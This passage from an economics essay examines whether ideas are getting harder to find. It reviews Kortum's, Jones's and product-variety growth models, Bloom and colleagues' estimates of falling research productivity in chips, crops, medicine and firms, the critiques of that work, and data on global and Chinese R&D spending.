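The results are very different if better ideas become rare more quickly. In an exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls by the same factor each time x rises by one. If that chance is e^(−x), the best of 1,000 draws is around 6.9, the best of 2,000 around 7.6 and the best of 4,000 around 8.3. Each doubling adds about 0.7, so exponentially growing research produces linear progress, and percentage growth falls towards zero. Chollet believes science follows this pattern. Whether growing inputs can sustain exponential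 progress therefore depends on the supply of exceptional ideas as well as the number of people looking for them.

Kortum could only partly match the model to American data. When he set it to reproduce the growth of both research employment and productivity, it predicted that the United States would devote a larger share of its resources to research than it actually did. He could match that share by using statistical estimates of how strongly research affects productivity, but industrial research then accounted for only 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth.

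Jones was uncomfortable with having to assume a Pareto distribution, and *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) does without it. He treats ideas as recipes that combine ingredients. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so ten ingredients make about 1,000 recipes and twenty make about a million. With the exponential tail, doubling the ingredients from ten to twenty also doubles the quality of the best recipe, from about 6.9 to about 13.9. If researchers work through an exponentially growing number of ingredients, technology grows exponentially even though very good ideas are rare. This assumption is demanding because each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so researchers must somehow evaluate as many new combinations as they had ever evaluated before. The economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream" when Romer presented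 such calculations.

The two search models make different predictions about patents. In Kortum's model, a constant number of valuable ideas each year is enough for steady growth, because each idea is a large improvement. In Jones's, each improvement is small, so the number has to rise exponentially. Kortum saw little trend in patent applications by Americans since the 1920s. Jones, with later data, finds that yearly patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially, which favours his model of combining ideas. But patent counts are weak evidence for either model. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that changes in patent law can alter the counts without any change in research.

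A more basic objection is that researchers in Kortum's 1994 model never learn where to look and keep drawing from the same distribution as the first researcher. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on the model, shows that growth falls to zero if this distribution is fixed and the number of researchers is constant. With an exponent of 3, for example, each doubling of technology makes success eight times less likely. If each success instead shifts the whole distribution upwards in proportion, the chance of beating the current best stays the same and constant effort sustains constant growth, as in Romer's model. Kortum left such spillovers out to keep the model simple, but said that they might well be important. The model therefore explains how difficulty could rise, but data are needed to show how far learning offsets it.

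### Is constant progress the natural expectation?

Scott Alexander claimed on Slate Star Codex that constant progress from exponentially growing inputs should be the "null hypothesis", and that anything else is almost inconceivable. His examples included psychology, economic growth and life expectancy. In 1930, remaining life expectancy at 65 was rising by about two years a decade. He calculated that if that gain had grown in proportion to the number of medical researchers, it would have reached ten years a decade by about 1955, and everyone would have become immortal.

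The semi-endogenous model supports much of this. If research effort grows at a constant rate and β is above zero, technology eventually grows at a constant rate too, whatever the starting level of technology or number of researchers. Alexander admitted he had no reason why inputs and difficulty should stay in balance. The model provides one, because progress itself makes the next step harder. No one has to adjust science budgets to keep progress steady, as Chollet suggested. Kortum adds a reason why the effort keeps growing. A patented improvement is worth more in a larger economy, and in his model its value rises at the same rate as the cost of finding it.

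Sport illustrates the search mechanism well. Alexander notes that the number of local marathons has grown from two in 1900 to more than 800 today, and the world's population has grown fivefold, yet record marathon times have fallen at a steady or declining pace. Each runner is like a draw, and the more draws there have been, the less likely the next one is to set a record.

But "almost inconceivable" is too strong. Bloom and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority of papers on economic growth in the decade before their study assumed constant research productivity, which implies that growth accelerates as research effort grows. That assumption is coherent, even though it fits the data badly.

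The result also depends partly on the choice of units. Life expectancy rises by years per decade, while the model describes percentage growth. Erdil and colleagues recommend the equation when exponentially growing inputs should eventually make the output grow exponentially. They suggest using this principle to decide whether to measure something directly, by its logarithm or by its exponential. This is a sensible way to fit a model, but it also means that an analyst who expects steady progress can often find a scale on which progress looks steady.

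Alexander's appeal to antiquity has a different problem, because the model can reconcile very different numbers of scientists with similar progress. He guesses that the Greek world had a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, doubts that we make a thousand times as many great discoveries, and suggests that a graph going back to Athens would have the same shape as one for the past century. But if β is 3 and Greek technology was a tenth as advanced as ours, the next proportional improvement was a thousand times easier for the Greeks than it is for us.

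But incomes did not grow at modern rates in the distant past. *Draft for comment* quotes Romer's calculation that if income was $40,000 in 2000 and had always grown at 2 percent a year, a person in the year 1000 would have lived on a hundredth of a cent a year. Growth must have accelerated at some point, which constant progress does not explain. The semi-endogenous model can explain it if research inputs grew more slowly before that. In *Growth* (1998), Jones notes that the economist Michael Kremer found the evidence on growth and population from one million BC to the twentieth century consistent with both this model and Romer's.

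So Alexander's expectation is reasonable for a field whose inputs have grown at a steady rate for several decades, but it gives no reason to expect the same pace after that growth slows. It also doesn't justify his fatalism about reform. He thought the conference participants who hoped to "fix" declining research productivity were close to insane. In the worked example, if a reform made every researcher twice as effective, research productivity would soon resume its decline and growth would return to 1.5 percent. But technology would be permanently 26 percent higher than without the reform, and much of that gain would arrive within a generation.

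### New product lines

Some economists disliked the conclusion that research policy cannot change long-run growth. In the late 1990s Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt, and Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson proposed a different explanation for why more researchers had not brought faster growth. Young's paper, *Growth Without Scale Effects*, was the first of these. In their models, a larger economy makes more kinds of products, and researchers spread out among them. What matters for growth is the number of researchers per product:

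growth rate of each product's quality = α · S / N

N is the number of products. Suppose an economy has a million researchers and 10,000 products, or 100 researchers per product. If its population doubles, it has two million researchers and 20,000 products, still 100 per product. Consumers gain from the wider choice, but each product improves at the same rate as before. Research therefore looks harder to someone who compares total research with average growth, even though research on any one product never gets harder.

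These models agree with Jones's that a growing population need not bring accelerating growth. They disagree about what happens when a larger share of people go into research. The economy in the example would then have 200 researchers per product if the share doubled, and quality would improve twice as fast forever. The predictions for a tripling of research effort, using β = 3 and λ = 1 for the semi-endogenous model, are:

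| Model | Share of people in research triples | Population triples | Population and researchers keep growing at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer | growth triples for good | growth triples for good | growth accelerates without end |
| Jones, Kortum, Segerstrom | growth triples, then returns to its old rate, with technology 44% higher | the same temporary boost | steady growth, proportional to population growth |
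| Young, Peretto, Howitt, Dinopoulos and Thompson | quality growth triples for good | quality growth unchanged once products have tripled | steady quality growth, set by the share of people in research |

In his 1998 survey, Jones objected that the product-variety models work only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to population. If it grows more slowly, each product gets more and more researchers and growth accelerates, as in Romer's model. If it grows faster, the number of researchers per product shrinks towards zero, quality stops improving, and growth comes only from new varieties, in proportion to population growth. The models also need β to be zero, or very close to it, within each product line. Jones's model needs only a positive β, but it also makes the demanding assumption that population keeps growing exponentially. He defends this assumption by pointing out that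 people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their numbers.

Exact proportionality has some support. Bloom and colleagues note that Peretto cites a large literature in which product variety and population rise together, over time and across countries. But American research effort has risen much faster than population. Bloom and colleagues find that it grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while Alexander puts population growth since 1930 at about 2.5-fold. If the number of products kept pace with population, researchers per product increased about ninefold, and the product-variety models predict a similar increase in growth. Productivity growth instead stayed roughly level or declined. Defenders could reply that the number of products grew as fast as research did, but then the models would lose their main attraction, which was that putting a larger share of people into research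 speeds up growth.

The more direct test is to follow individual products, which is a large part of why Bloom and colleagues collected data on chips, crops and medical treatments. The product-variety models predict that a single product will improve faster if more people work on it. Chips did not improve faster, despite the eighteenfold rise in research effort. The other cases also point to a positive β, which Jones says "raises questions" about this class of models. Bloom and colleagues concede that their case studies may not be representative.

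It also leaves open the possibility that improvements to each product line run out while inventors keep opening new lines, as they did with steam, then electric power, and later semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues reply with the extreme case in which no existing product ever improves and all growth comes from new lines. That is Romer's original model with A reinterpreted as the number of products, so a constant number of researchers should keep the number of products growing by a constant percentage. The national figures contradict this for the same reason they contradicted Romer, since the number of researchers multiplied without a corresponding rise in growth.

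## How fast research has become harder

Most of the evidence on rising difficulty comes from one project, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Bloom and colleagues circulated as a working paper in 2017 and published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They measured whether research productivity stayed constant over several decades, as Romer's rule requires. They did this for the American economy as a whole and for computer chips, four crops, several diseases and hundreds of companies.

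### The American economy

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the growth of total factor productivity in each decade since the 1930s. They measured research input by investment in "intellectual property products" from the national accounts, which is mostly research and development (R&D) but also includes software, books, music and films. They divided this spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college to get the effective number of researchers.

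Between the 1930s and the period from 2000 to 2014, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, while productivity growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or 5.1 percent a year. Nearly all of the fall comes from the growth in research effort. If productivity had kept growing at its 1930s rate, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold, so the result hardly depends on the much-debated slowdown in American growth.

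Research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, though it rose slightly in the 1990s because productivity growth recovered, rising by more than research effort did.

### Chips, crops and medicine

National figures combine many industries and many causes of growth, so the case studies follow single technologies. For chips, the economists assumed that transistor counts had grown by a steady 35 percent a year since 1971. They calculated the 18-fold rise in research effort by 2014 from the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers worldwide.

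It is hard to decide which spending to count. In 1970, 75 percent of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8 percent were, so a lot of its later research probably had little to do with fitting more transistors on a chip. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the fall in research productivity shrank from 18-fold to eightfold. Under a broader definition, the fall was 26-fold. For Intel alone it was 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's R&D in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's growth. The published article also replaced transistor counts with the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity, which gave declines of between fivefold and 13-fold.

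The blog Nintil tried to overturn the chip result and could not. Its author suspected that the sample mixed companies with very different businesses, so he kept only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the makers of chip-making equipment. Their effective research effort still rose 8.1-fold between 1995 and 2015. He thought this agreed with the estimate of an eightfold decline in research productivity, but that decline took 43 years. Over his 20-year period, productivity would have fallen by more than 10 percent a year. TSMC was also expanding rapidly, so his figure has the same problem as the one for Intel alone.

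Nintil also found a reason to doubt that harder problems explain all of the measured decline. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel increased its R&D spending 6.7-fold and its competitor AMD only 2.4-fold. Yet from 2016 to 2020, the speed of AMD's processors on a standard test rose sixfold, compared with 1.5-fold for Intel's. The comparison is not entirely fair, because AMD had TSMC make its chips and could learn from Intel's earlier work, but it suggests that part of the decline could come from a dominant company spending its money badly.

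For crops, Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of yields per acre with research on each crop between 1969 and 2009. They first counted only research on better seeds, then also included research on protecting crops, for example with pesticides.

| Crop | Effort, seeds only | Research productivity, seeds only | Effort, with crop protection | Research productivity, with crop protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
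| Corn | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
| Soybeans | up 23-fold | down 19-fold | up 7.3-fold | down 5.8-fold |
| Wheat | up 6.1-fold | down 12-fold | up 2-fold | down 3.8-fold |
| Cotton | up 10.6-fold | down 3.8-fold | up 1.7-fold | up about 1.7-fold |

The last entry for cotton is the clearest exception in the study. The figures imply that cotton yields were growing nearly three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, while research, including crop protection, less than doubled. By contrast, corn yield growth fell by more than half despite a large increase in research.

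Bloom and colleagues argued that farmers moving onto poorer land, which would hide the benefit of better seeds, was unlikely to explain the results. They said that the area planted with some crops had shrunk, and that land quality would have had to fall exponentially, at an implausible rate, to account for them.

The medical figures are less certain because data on R&D spending by disease are hard to obtain. The economists instead counted papers and clinical trials, and compared them with the years of life gained from lower death rates. For all cancers combined, the number of papers rose by a factor of 3.5 between 1975 and 2006, and research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2. The number of trials rose by a factor of 14, and by that measure productivity fell by a factor of 4.8. For heart disease, productivity fell by a factor of 5.3 using papers and 25 using trials. The two measures differ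 so much that the decline itself is much better established than its speed.

Cancer research also became more productive before it became less so. From 1975 to the mid-1980s, the years of life gained per unit of research rose substantially, both for all cancers together and for breast cancer. Bloom and colleagues suggested that in some fields ideas become easier to find at first and harder later. This fits Wagner-Döbler's finding that extra people added more to mathematics and physics in their early phases. Cases like these justify the "mostly" in the title of Matt Clancy's review of this literature in What's New Under the Sun, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*.

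### Companies

Because the technologies they had picked might be unusual, the economists also studied American listed companies that reported R&D spending. They measured ideas by the growth of a company's sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker, averaged over a decade. Among the 469 companies they could follow across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold while research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell 9.2-fold, or 11 percent a year. Research productivity rose at 12 percent of the companies and stayed roughly constant at about 4 percent.

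For the published version, Bloom and colleagues added census data on manufacturing firms, which showed research productivity declining by 7.8 percent a year. The decline was 6 percent a year when they measured research effort by the number of scientists instead of spending, so it does not come from how they adjusted spending for wages.

Other researchers have found similar declines elsewhere. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* includes an analysis of German firms, whose R&D staff grew by 3.3 percent a year while their research productivity fell by 5.2 percent a year. The German sample has more small and privately held firms than the American one.

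Company figures are the weakest evidence, because a company's growth depends on much besides its research. The asset manager GSFM estimates in *The Productivity Paradox* that median research productivity at 1,218 American firms fell by 10 percent a year between 1975 and 2024, which matches the earlier result. But it also estimates that Apple's fell by almost 40 percent a year from 2005 to 2024, which compounds to a more than thousandfold decline over 19 years. Apple's R&D resources grew only ninefold in that time, so most of the estimated decline must come from Apple's slower growth. A company that already sells phones to much of the world cannot grow as fast as it did in the early years of the iPhone, however good its engineers are.

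### From yearly decline to β

The yearly fall in research productivity depends on how fast a technology advances as well as on β. To separate the two, Bloom and colleagues divided the fall by the technology's growth rate:

β = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth of the technology

For chips, β is 6.8 / 35, or about 0.2. For the American economy, the working paper's summary table shows research productivity falling by 5.3 percent a year, with a β of 3.4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the later estimate as 3.1. The last column below, calculated from β, shows how much harder the next proportional improvement becomes when the technology doubles.

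| Technology | Growth per year | Fall in research productivity per year | β | Difficulty after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 35% | 6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Listed companies' sales | about 10% | 11.1% | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Cotton, seed research | about 1.4% | 3.4% | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| American economy | about 1.6% | 5.1–5.3% | 3.1 | 8.6 times |
| Soybeans, seed research | about 1.2% | 7.3% | 6.3 | 79 times |
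| Wheat, seed research | about 0.9% | 6.1% | 6.8 | 110 times |
| Corn, seed research | about 1.4% | 9.9% | 7.2 | 150 times |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy, despite the lower β, because chips advanced much further. Each doubling of the transistor count made the next one about 15 percent harder. But chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, and 21 increases of 15 percent compound to roughly the 18-fold rise in effort. The American economy takes more than 40 years to double its productivity, and each doubling makes further progress more than eight times as hard.

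The β figures suggest that chip research was further from exhaustion than research in general and was a better place to spend money, although the yearly figures alone might suggest the reverse. If research effort grew by 4 percent a year in both cases, the steady-state formula would give growth of about 20 percent a year for chips and 1.3 percent for the economy. Bloom and colleagues think that companies kept expanding chip research because so many industries wanted better computers.

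The crop figures need more caution. Corn yields rose by only about 75 percent over the 40 years, so the 150-fold increase for a full doubling is an extrapolation. Counting research on crop protection as well lowers β from 7.2 to 4.5 for corn, and from 2.5 to −0.9 for cotton. A negative β means research became easier as yields rose.

Comparisons of β across fields also depend on how progress is measured. Transistors fill a surface, so halving their length and width fits four times as many on a chip. Progress measured by transistor length instead of the number per chip is therefore half as fast, and β is 0.4. That is still far below 3.1, but no single number describes how quickly chip research gets harder. The same calculation is now common for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, calculates the returns to that research from the growth rates of algorithmic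 efficiency and research effort.

### What counts as an improvement

The most persistent criticism is of defining an idea as a fixed percentage improvement. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, recalculated the chip result by defining an idea as a fixed number of added transistors. Chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times the research effort. By that definition, research productivity rose 64,000-fold instead of falling 18-fold.

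Engineers could have ideas of either kind. A design that needs 10 percent fewer components for each transistor saves a percentage of the area, while a thinner coating might save a fixed amount of material. Guzey and colleagues complained that the economists never checked which kind chip designers have. The economists had acknowledged that their definition was a convenience, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title.

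Guzey and colleagues also objected that the definition changes between case studies. For medicine, the economists counted years of life gained rather than percentage increases in life expectancy, reasoning that life expectancy tends to rise linearly. But they used percentages for crop yields, which also rose linearly. If analysts choose the unit that makes past progress look constant, measured research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises, whatever those researchers achieve. The critics calculated that research productivity in medicine rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006 when measured in a logarithmic unit, which treats each extra year of life as harder to gain than the last.

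This is a good criticism of the claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere. It is a weaker objection to the measurements that matter for forecasting growth, because changing the unit reverses the result only where β is below 1. In the economy as a whole, productivity was about three times as high at the end of the period as in the 1930s and was growing a little over half as fast, so the absolute gain each year was almost twice as large. Because research effort was 23 times as large, each researcher's absolute contribution fell roughly 13-fold, compared with 41-fold by the proportional measure.

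The same is true of corn. Even if yields rose by the same number of bushels every year, as the critics say, the gain in bushels per researcher fell by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on which research one counts. The corn example in Clancy's OECD review has a different result because it counts all American agricultural research rather than only research on corn.

For chips, whether research has become harder depends on the unit used to measure progress. The proportional unit is the right one for judging whether growing inputs can sustain a given percentage rate of progress, and by that measure the required effort rose 18-fold. This does not mean that chip engineers became less useful. Nintil accepted the proportional unit for chips but still found the usual explanation incomplete. The particle collider at CERN is far more complicated than Marie Curie's laboratory, but its builders also had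 computers and better materials. Nintil saw no obvious reason why projects should become harder faster than tools improve, and the data do not provide one.

Another objection is that total factor productivity is a poor measure of innovation, a point that Guzey and colleagues put much more strongly. Bloom and colleagues partly answer this in the published article. Research effort in most of the cases doubled every 10 to 15 years, so a better measure of progress would support constant research productivity only if it showed growth rates that also doubled every 10 to 15 years. As they noted, correcting an error that understated growth by one percentage point in every decade would not be enough, because growth would be higher throughout but would still not accelerate.

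### What else is in the measured decline

Some of the measured decline may come from duplicated work. Bloom and colleagues assumed that doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas (λ = 1). But two laboratories may spend a year on the same discovery. The second adds to measured effort but not to progress, so the duplication shows up as rising difficulty.

Adjusting for this with a λ of 3/4 makes effort growth of 4.3 percent a year worth only about 3.2 percent. That removes about one percentage point from the 5.1 percent yearly fall in research productivity and reduces β from 3.1 to 2.4, the figure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The predicted steady growth rate barely changes, because it depends on λ divided by β, and both fall by about a quarter. The economists also halved the growth of effort, which they considered an extreme correction, and still found that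 research productivity declined.

A field that hires its best candidates first has to expand by hiring less able people. Dividing spending by an average skilled wage allows for this if pay reflects ability, because each lower-paid recruit counts as less than a full researcher. If weaker recruits earn the same as everyone else, their lower output counts as rising difficulty. Nintil doubted that pay reflects ability in universities, where an academic who is coasting may earn as much as an inventive colleague, but he thought the assumption more reasonable for chip companies.

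The choice of wage adds a smaller error. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able. Graduates' average income would then have risen more slowly than the pay of a researcher of constant ability, and the method would overstate the growth of research effort. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used income per person instead.

The national figures also leave out foreign research, although American companies use foreign discoveries. If research grew more slowly abroad than in the United States, the effort behind American progress grew by less than 23-fold and the estimates overstate how much difficulty rose, whereas faster growth abroad would mean they understate it. Bloom and colleagues thought that reasonable adjustments would not change the basic result. The problem is smaller for chips, since their sample includes foreign companies such as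 Samsung, but the method applies American wages to Asian and European laboratories, so it undercounts researchers who earned less than Americans.

Erdil and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that the data cannot show that research effort causes growth at all. Effort rose steeply while growth stayed level, which could mean that harder problems cancelled the benefit of extra researchers, or that measured effort had very little effect on growth, so that λ was close to zero. The economists' estimate implies that each 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 percent (1 divided by 3.1). Erdil and colleagues accept this figure if λ is well above zero, but they say the evidence for that must come from outside the study.

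In the usual interpretation, research became 41 times less productive and the additional researchers kept progress going. If λ is near zero, difficulty may hardly have risen, but hiring more researchers would not help. Chips probably would not have improved as fast with one-eighteenth of the engineers, but the study assumes this and does not test it.

### Ideas or growth

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge earlier work in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They argue that earlier studies never observed ideas directly, but assumed that ideas had moved in step with growth. For example, if breeders developed better seeds but farmers were slow to adopt them, yields would stagnate and seed research would look unproductive.

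The team matched American patents to confidential Census Bureau records covering nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021. They found the familiar puzzle in their data, as R&D spending rose about threefold after inflation while the growth of sales per worker stayed roughly flat. They then measured the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth.

The number of patents per dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times its initial level. The ratio fell among listed companies, which may explain why earlier researchers saw a decline. Listed companies' share of patents dropped from 63 to 55 percent. Breakthrough patents are defined here as those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Manufacturers' share of these fell from 73 to 12 percent as firms in software, information and professional services replaced manufacturers.

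Fort and colleagues also found that in the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D spending by 10 percent obtained about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, such a firm obtained about 4.6 percent more. They do not claim that the extra spending caused all the extra patents, since a promising opportunity could raise both. But such opportunities could explain the trend only if they had become more important over time, which would be odd if ideas were running out.

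The results are more mixed on whether the average firm patents less than it used to with the same research inputs. Only two of 18 versions of the test showed a clear long-run decline. But one of those two deserves more weight than the other versions because it is the most direct, comparing ordinary patents with R&D spending.

In the second step, Fort and colleagues compared the growth of each firm's stock of patents with the growth of its sales per worker. The relationship was positive and did not weaken. But the growth that firms achieved for reasons unrelated to their own patents declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues mention that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas. If so, it is harder to distinguish scarce ideas from scarce growth, because ideas that are less useful to other firms are poorer ideas for the economy as a whole.

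The magazine Asterisk used the April 2025 version of this work to argue that the problem lies in markets. Productivity rises when individual firms improve and when the best firms win customers from the rest. Asterisk cites research by Decker and colleagues, which found that American firms kept improving at their old rate while less productive firms gained market share. Akcigit and Ates attributed almost all of the related decline in business dynamism to lagging firms' failure to catch up with the leaders. Asterisk gives no definite cause but suggests market power, regulation or weaker financing of promising companies as possibilities.

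Asterisk reported that firms produced three times as many breakthrough patents per R&D dollar as in 1977, but in the 2026 version that ratio surged during the personal-computer and internet boom and then fell back, ending above its starting level. Asterisk also reported that the stock-market value of the average patent had fallen, and took this as a sign that markets reward good technology less. The fall could equally mean that the average patent protects a smaller improvement.

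Patents are an awkward measure of whether research has become harder. Companies keep some inventions secret, patent offices change their standards, and one patent can cover a much larger advance than another. Fort and colleagues address some of these problems by counting citations and breakthroughs, and by arguing that if patents had become worse, their link with growth would have weakened. But that link is between percentage growth in a firm's stock of patents and percentage growth in its sales. As the stock gets larger, the firm needs more new patents for the same percentage increase, so the link could stay stable even if each new patent added less. Jones's recipe model predicts this pattern, in which the number of new ideas keeps rising but each is a smaller improvement.

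The critics have a stronger case against how others have used β. Fort and colleagues point out that economists can always fit the equation to the data by choosing a different β for each industry and period. β is supposed to describe how past discoveries affect future ones, but it then also absorbs changes in regulation, market structure or research policy. Bloom and colleagues themselves suggested that companies might be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position, which would lower measured research productivity without making any discovery harder.

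Weaker markets could plausibly explain the recent slowdown, but not most of the long decline in research productivity. American productivity growth has fallen by less than half since the 1930s, and a market failure could account for that. The remaining 23-fold decline in research productivity arose because research expanded enormously while growth failed to accelerate. For weaker markets to explain that too, they would have had to get steadily worse at using ideas for 70 years, at almost exactly the rate that research grew. Asterisk rejects a similar coincidence in discussing why American growth has been so steady. Since 1977 research has grown only about threefold, so weaker markets could explain a large part of the decline over that period.

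## How fast research inputs have grown, and how long they can

With a β of about 3, technology can keep growing at a steady rate only while research effort grows about three times as fast. American research effort grew that fast from the 1930s to the early 2000s, at 4.3 percent a year. Research effort cannot grow at that rate forever, so the remaining room for expansion matters. In recent decades, much of the expansion in research has come from China.

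### Scientists since 1900

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price estimated in *Science Since Babylon* (1961) that the number of scientists was doubling about every 15 years, or growing by 4.7 percent a year. He also claimed that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were still alive. Eric Gastfriend later checked both claims in *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* by counting the doctorates that universities award each year. He found that the number had doubled about every 18 years since 1961, or grown by 3.9 percent a year.

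The claim about living scientists is mostly another way of stating the growth rate. Gastfriend assumed that scientists earn their doctorates at 27 and die at 80, 53 years later. If the yearly number of new scientists has always doubled every T years, then

share of all scientists now alive = 1 − 2^(−53/T)

The share is 91 percent with a doubling time of 15 years and 87 percent with 18 years. Gastfriend's count gave 90 percent. If the number of new scientists grew by only 1 percent a year from now on, the share would eventually fall to about 41 percent.

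Price thought in 1961 that this growth was already nearing its end. In 1994 the physicist David Goodstein argued that it had ended, in a "Big Crunch" that would slow scientific progress. His evidence came mainly from the United States, where the number of new doctorates had grown exponentially until 1971 and then begun to level off. But China awarded more and more doctorates from the 1980s, and Gastfriend's worldwide total kept growing exponentially.

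Gastfriend's total covers only the United States, Britain, Australia, India and China. Most of the figures outside the United States start in 1999, and he estimated the earlier years by drawing a straight line back to each country's first doctorates. His count probably overstates world growth because it leaves out Germany, France, Japan and the Soviet Union, which had large research systems long before China did.

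Other measures give different speeds. Gastfriend found that the number of patents doubled about every 19 years. He also cites an estimate by Lutz Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz that the number of papers doubled every nine years in the second half of the twentieth century. The number of papers has grown more slowly since. *Discovery* (2026), a report from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, counts 2.2 million papers published in 2014 and 3.5 million in 2024, a doubling time of about 15 years.

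Gastfriend uses an example to answer critics who say these figures only show falling standards. Suppose other scientists could replicate two-thirds of published findings in 1900 but only one-third today. He estimates that the number of papers doubled about seven times in the twentieth century, so halving their quality would cancel one doubling and leave six. A fall in quality that continued every year would matter much more.

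### Spending and staff today

NCSES puts the world's spending on research and development at $3.48 trillion in 2024, converted at purchasing power parities, which are exchange rates calculated so that a dollar buys the same amount in every country.

| Economy | Spending in 2024 | Share of GDP | World share, 2000 | World share, 2010 | World share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | $1,028 billion | 2.7% | 4.8% | 16.2% | 29.6% |
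| United States | $1,009 billion | 3.4% | 38.9% | 31.2% | 29.0% |
| European Union | $612 billion | 2.1% | 23.6% | 21.0% | 17.6% |
| Japan | $234 billion | 3.6% | 14.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Other countries | about $600 billion | | 18.3% | 20.9% | 17.1% |

The OECD (2026), whose members are mostly rich countries, puts the world total higher, at about $3.8 trillion. Non-members other than China, including India and Brazil, account for close to $0.4 trillion of that. India's research spending is therefore still a small part of the world total, although India has about as many people as China.

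India's research is growing quickly, though. NCSES counts 258,000 Indian papers in 2024, nearly three times as many as in 2014. Paper counts are a poor measure of progress, but they follow the number of people doing research, as Chollet pointed out.

China spent 3.93 trillion yuan on research in 2025, 8.2 percent more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026). Growth had averaged 10 percent a year since 2020.

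Most of the extra money paid for extra people. Science and Technology Daily's *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (2026) reports that the number of full-time research staff rose from 5.24 million in 2020 to 7.95 million in 2025, an increase of 8.7 percent a year. Spending per worker therefore grew just over 1 percent a year.

The expansion is slowing. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025) puts spending at 480,000 yuan per full-time worker, which implies 7.57 million workers. The bureau's communiqué for 2025 puts it at 487,000 yuan, which implies 8.07 million workers, slightly more than the newspaper's figure. By these numbers, China's research staff grew by 6.6 percent in 2025.

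Researchers make up 42 percent of China's research staff, and technicians and support staff make up the rest (OECD, 2026). The average share of researchers in the OECD and the European Union is 68 percent. At 42 percent, China would have had about 3.4 million researchers in 2025. The OECD series in CEIC's *China Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development* implies about 2.64 million in 2022, so the number has grown by nearly 9 percent a year since.

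Longer comparisons are less reliable. In CEIC's data, the number of researchers in Chinese businesses rose from 126,000 in 1991 to 1.54 million in 2022. But the surveys before 2000 covered only large and medium-sized companies, and in 2009 China changed its definition of a researcher and surveyed more organisations. Some of the twelvefold increase comes from these changes.

Rich countries have also kept adding researchers. In the average OECD country, researchers' share of all workers rose from 0.8 percent in 2015 to 1.1 percent in 2024. Rich countries' research spending has grown more slowly than China's. In 2024, after inflation, it rose by more than 5 percent in both Japan and South Korea, 3.4 percent in the United States and 0.4 percent in the European Union, and fell by 0.4 percent in Germany.

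### Why China ranks both first and second

Xinhua calls China the world's second-largest spender on research. *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (Ostertag, 2026), an article for a Washington think tank, ranks it first. The rankings differ because the two sources convert yuan into dollars differently.

The OECD calculates that China spent about half as much on research as the United States in 2024 at market exchange rates. But prices are lower in China. By the latest estimate, 3.5 yuan buy as much there as a dollar does in the United States, which puts Chinese spending at 102 percent of the American level. An earlier estimate, for 2020, was 4 yuan to the dollar, which would put Chinese spending at 90 to 95 percent. China's 2 percent lead is therefore smaller than the uncertainty about prices.

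Chinese officials evidently use market exchange rates. In the Chinese-language report *China's R&D Spending Passed 3.9 Trillion Yuan in 2025* (Liu, 2026), a statistician from the national bureau ranks Germany third and Japan fourth, and says that China spends 3.4 times as much as Germany. With the price adjustment, Japan is ahead of Germany, and China spends 5.3 times as much as Germany. Some reports that put China second adjust for prices but use older data. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) says that China has reached 96 percent of the American level, up from 72 percent a decade ago, but the 96 percent is the OECD's figure for 2023.

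Neither conversion gives the effective number of researchers, because both leave out what researchers cost. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year in the United States and $50,000 in China, $15 million pays for 100 researchers for a year in the United States and 300 in China. The advantage is smaller when laboratories also buy imported microscopes or chips, which cost about the same everywhere.

Bloom and colleagues' alternative to the skilled wage, income per person, makes the comparison simple because it is GDP divided by population:

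effective number of researchers = research spending ÷ income per person = research share of GDP × population

For China in 2024, that is 2.69 percent of 1.408 billion people, or about 38 million. For the United States, it is 3.44 percent of about 340 million, or about 12 million. The actual numbers of researchers are lower, since a researcher costs several times the average income, but the ratio of China's figure to the American one, about three to one, is informative.

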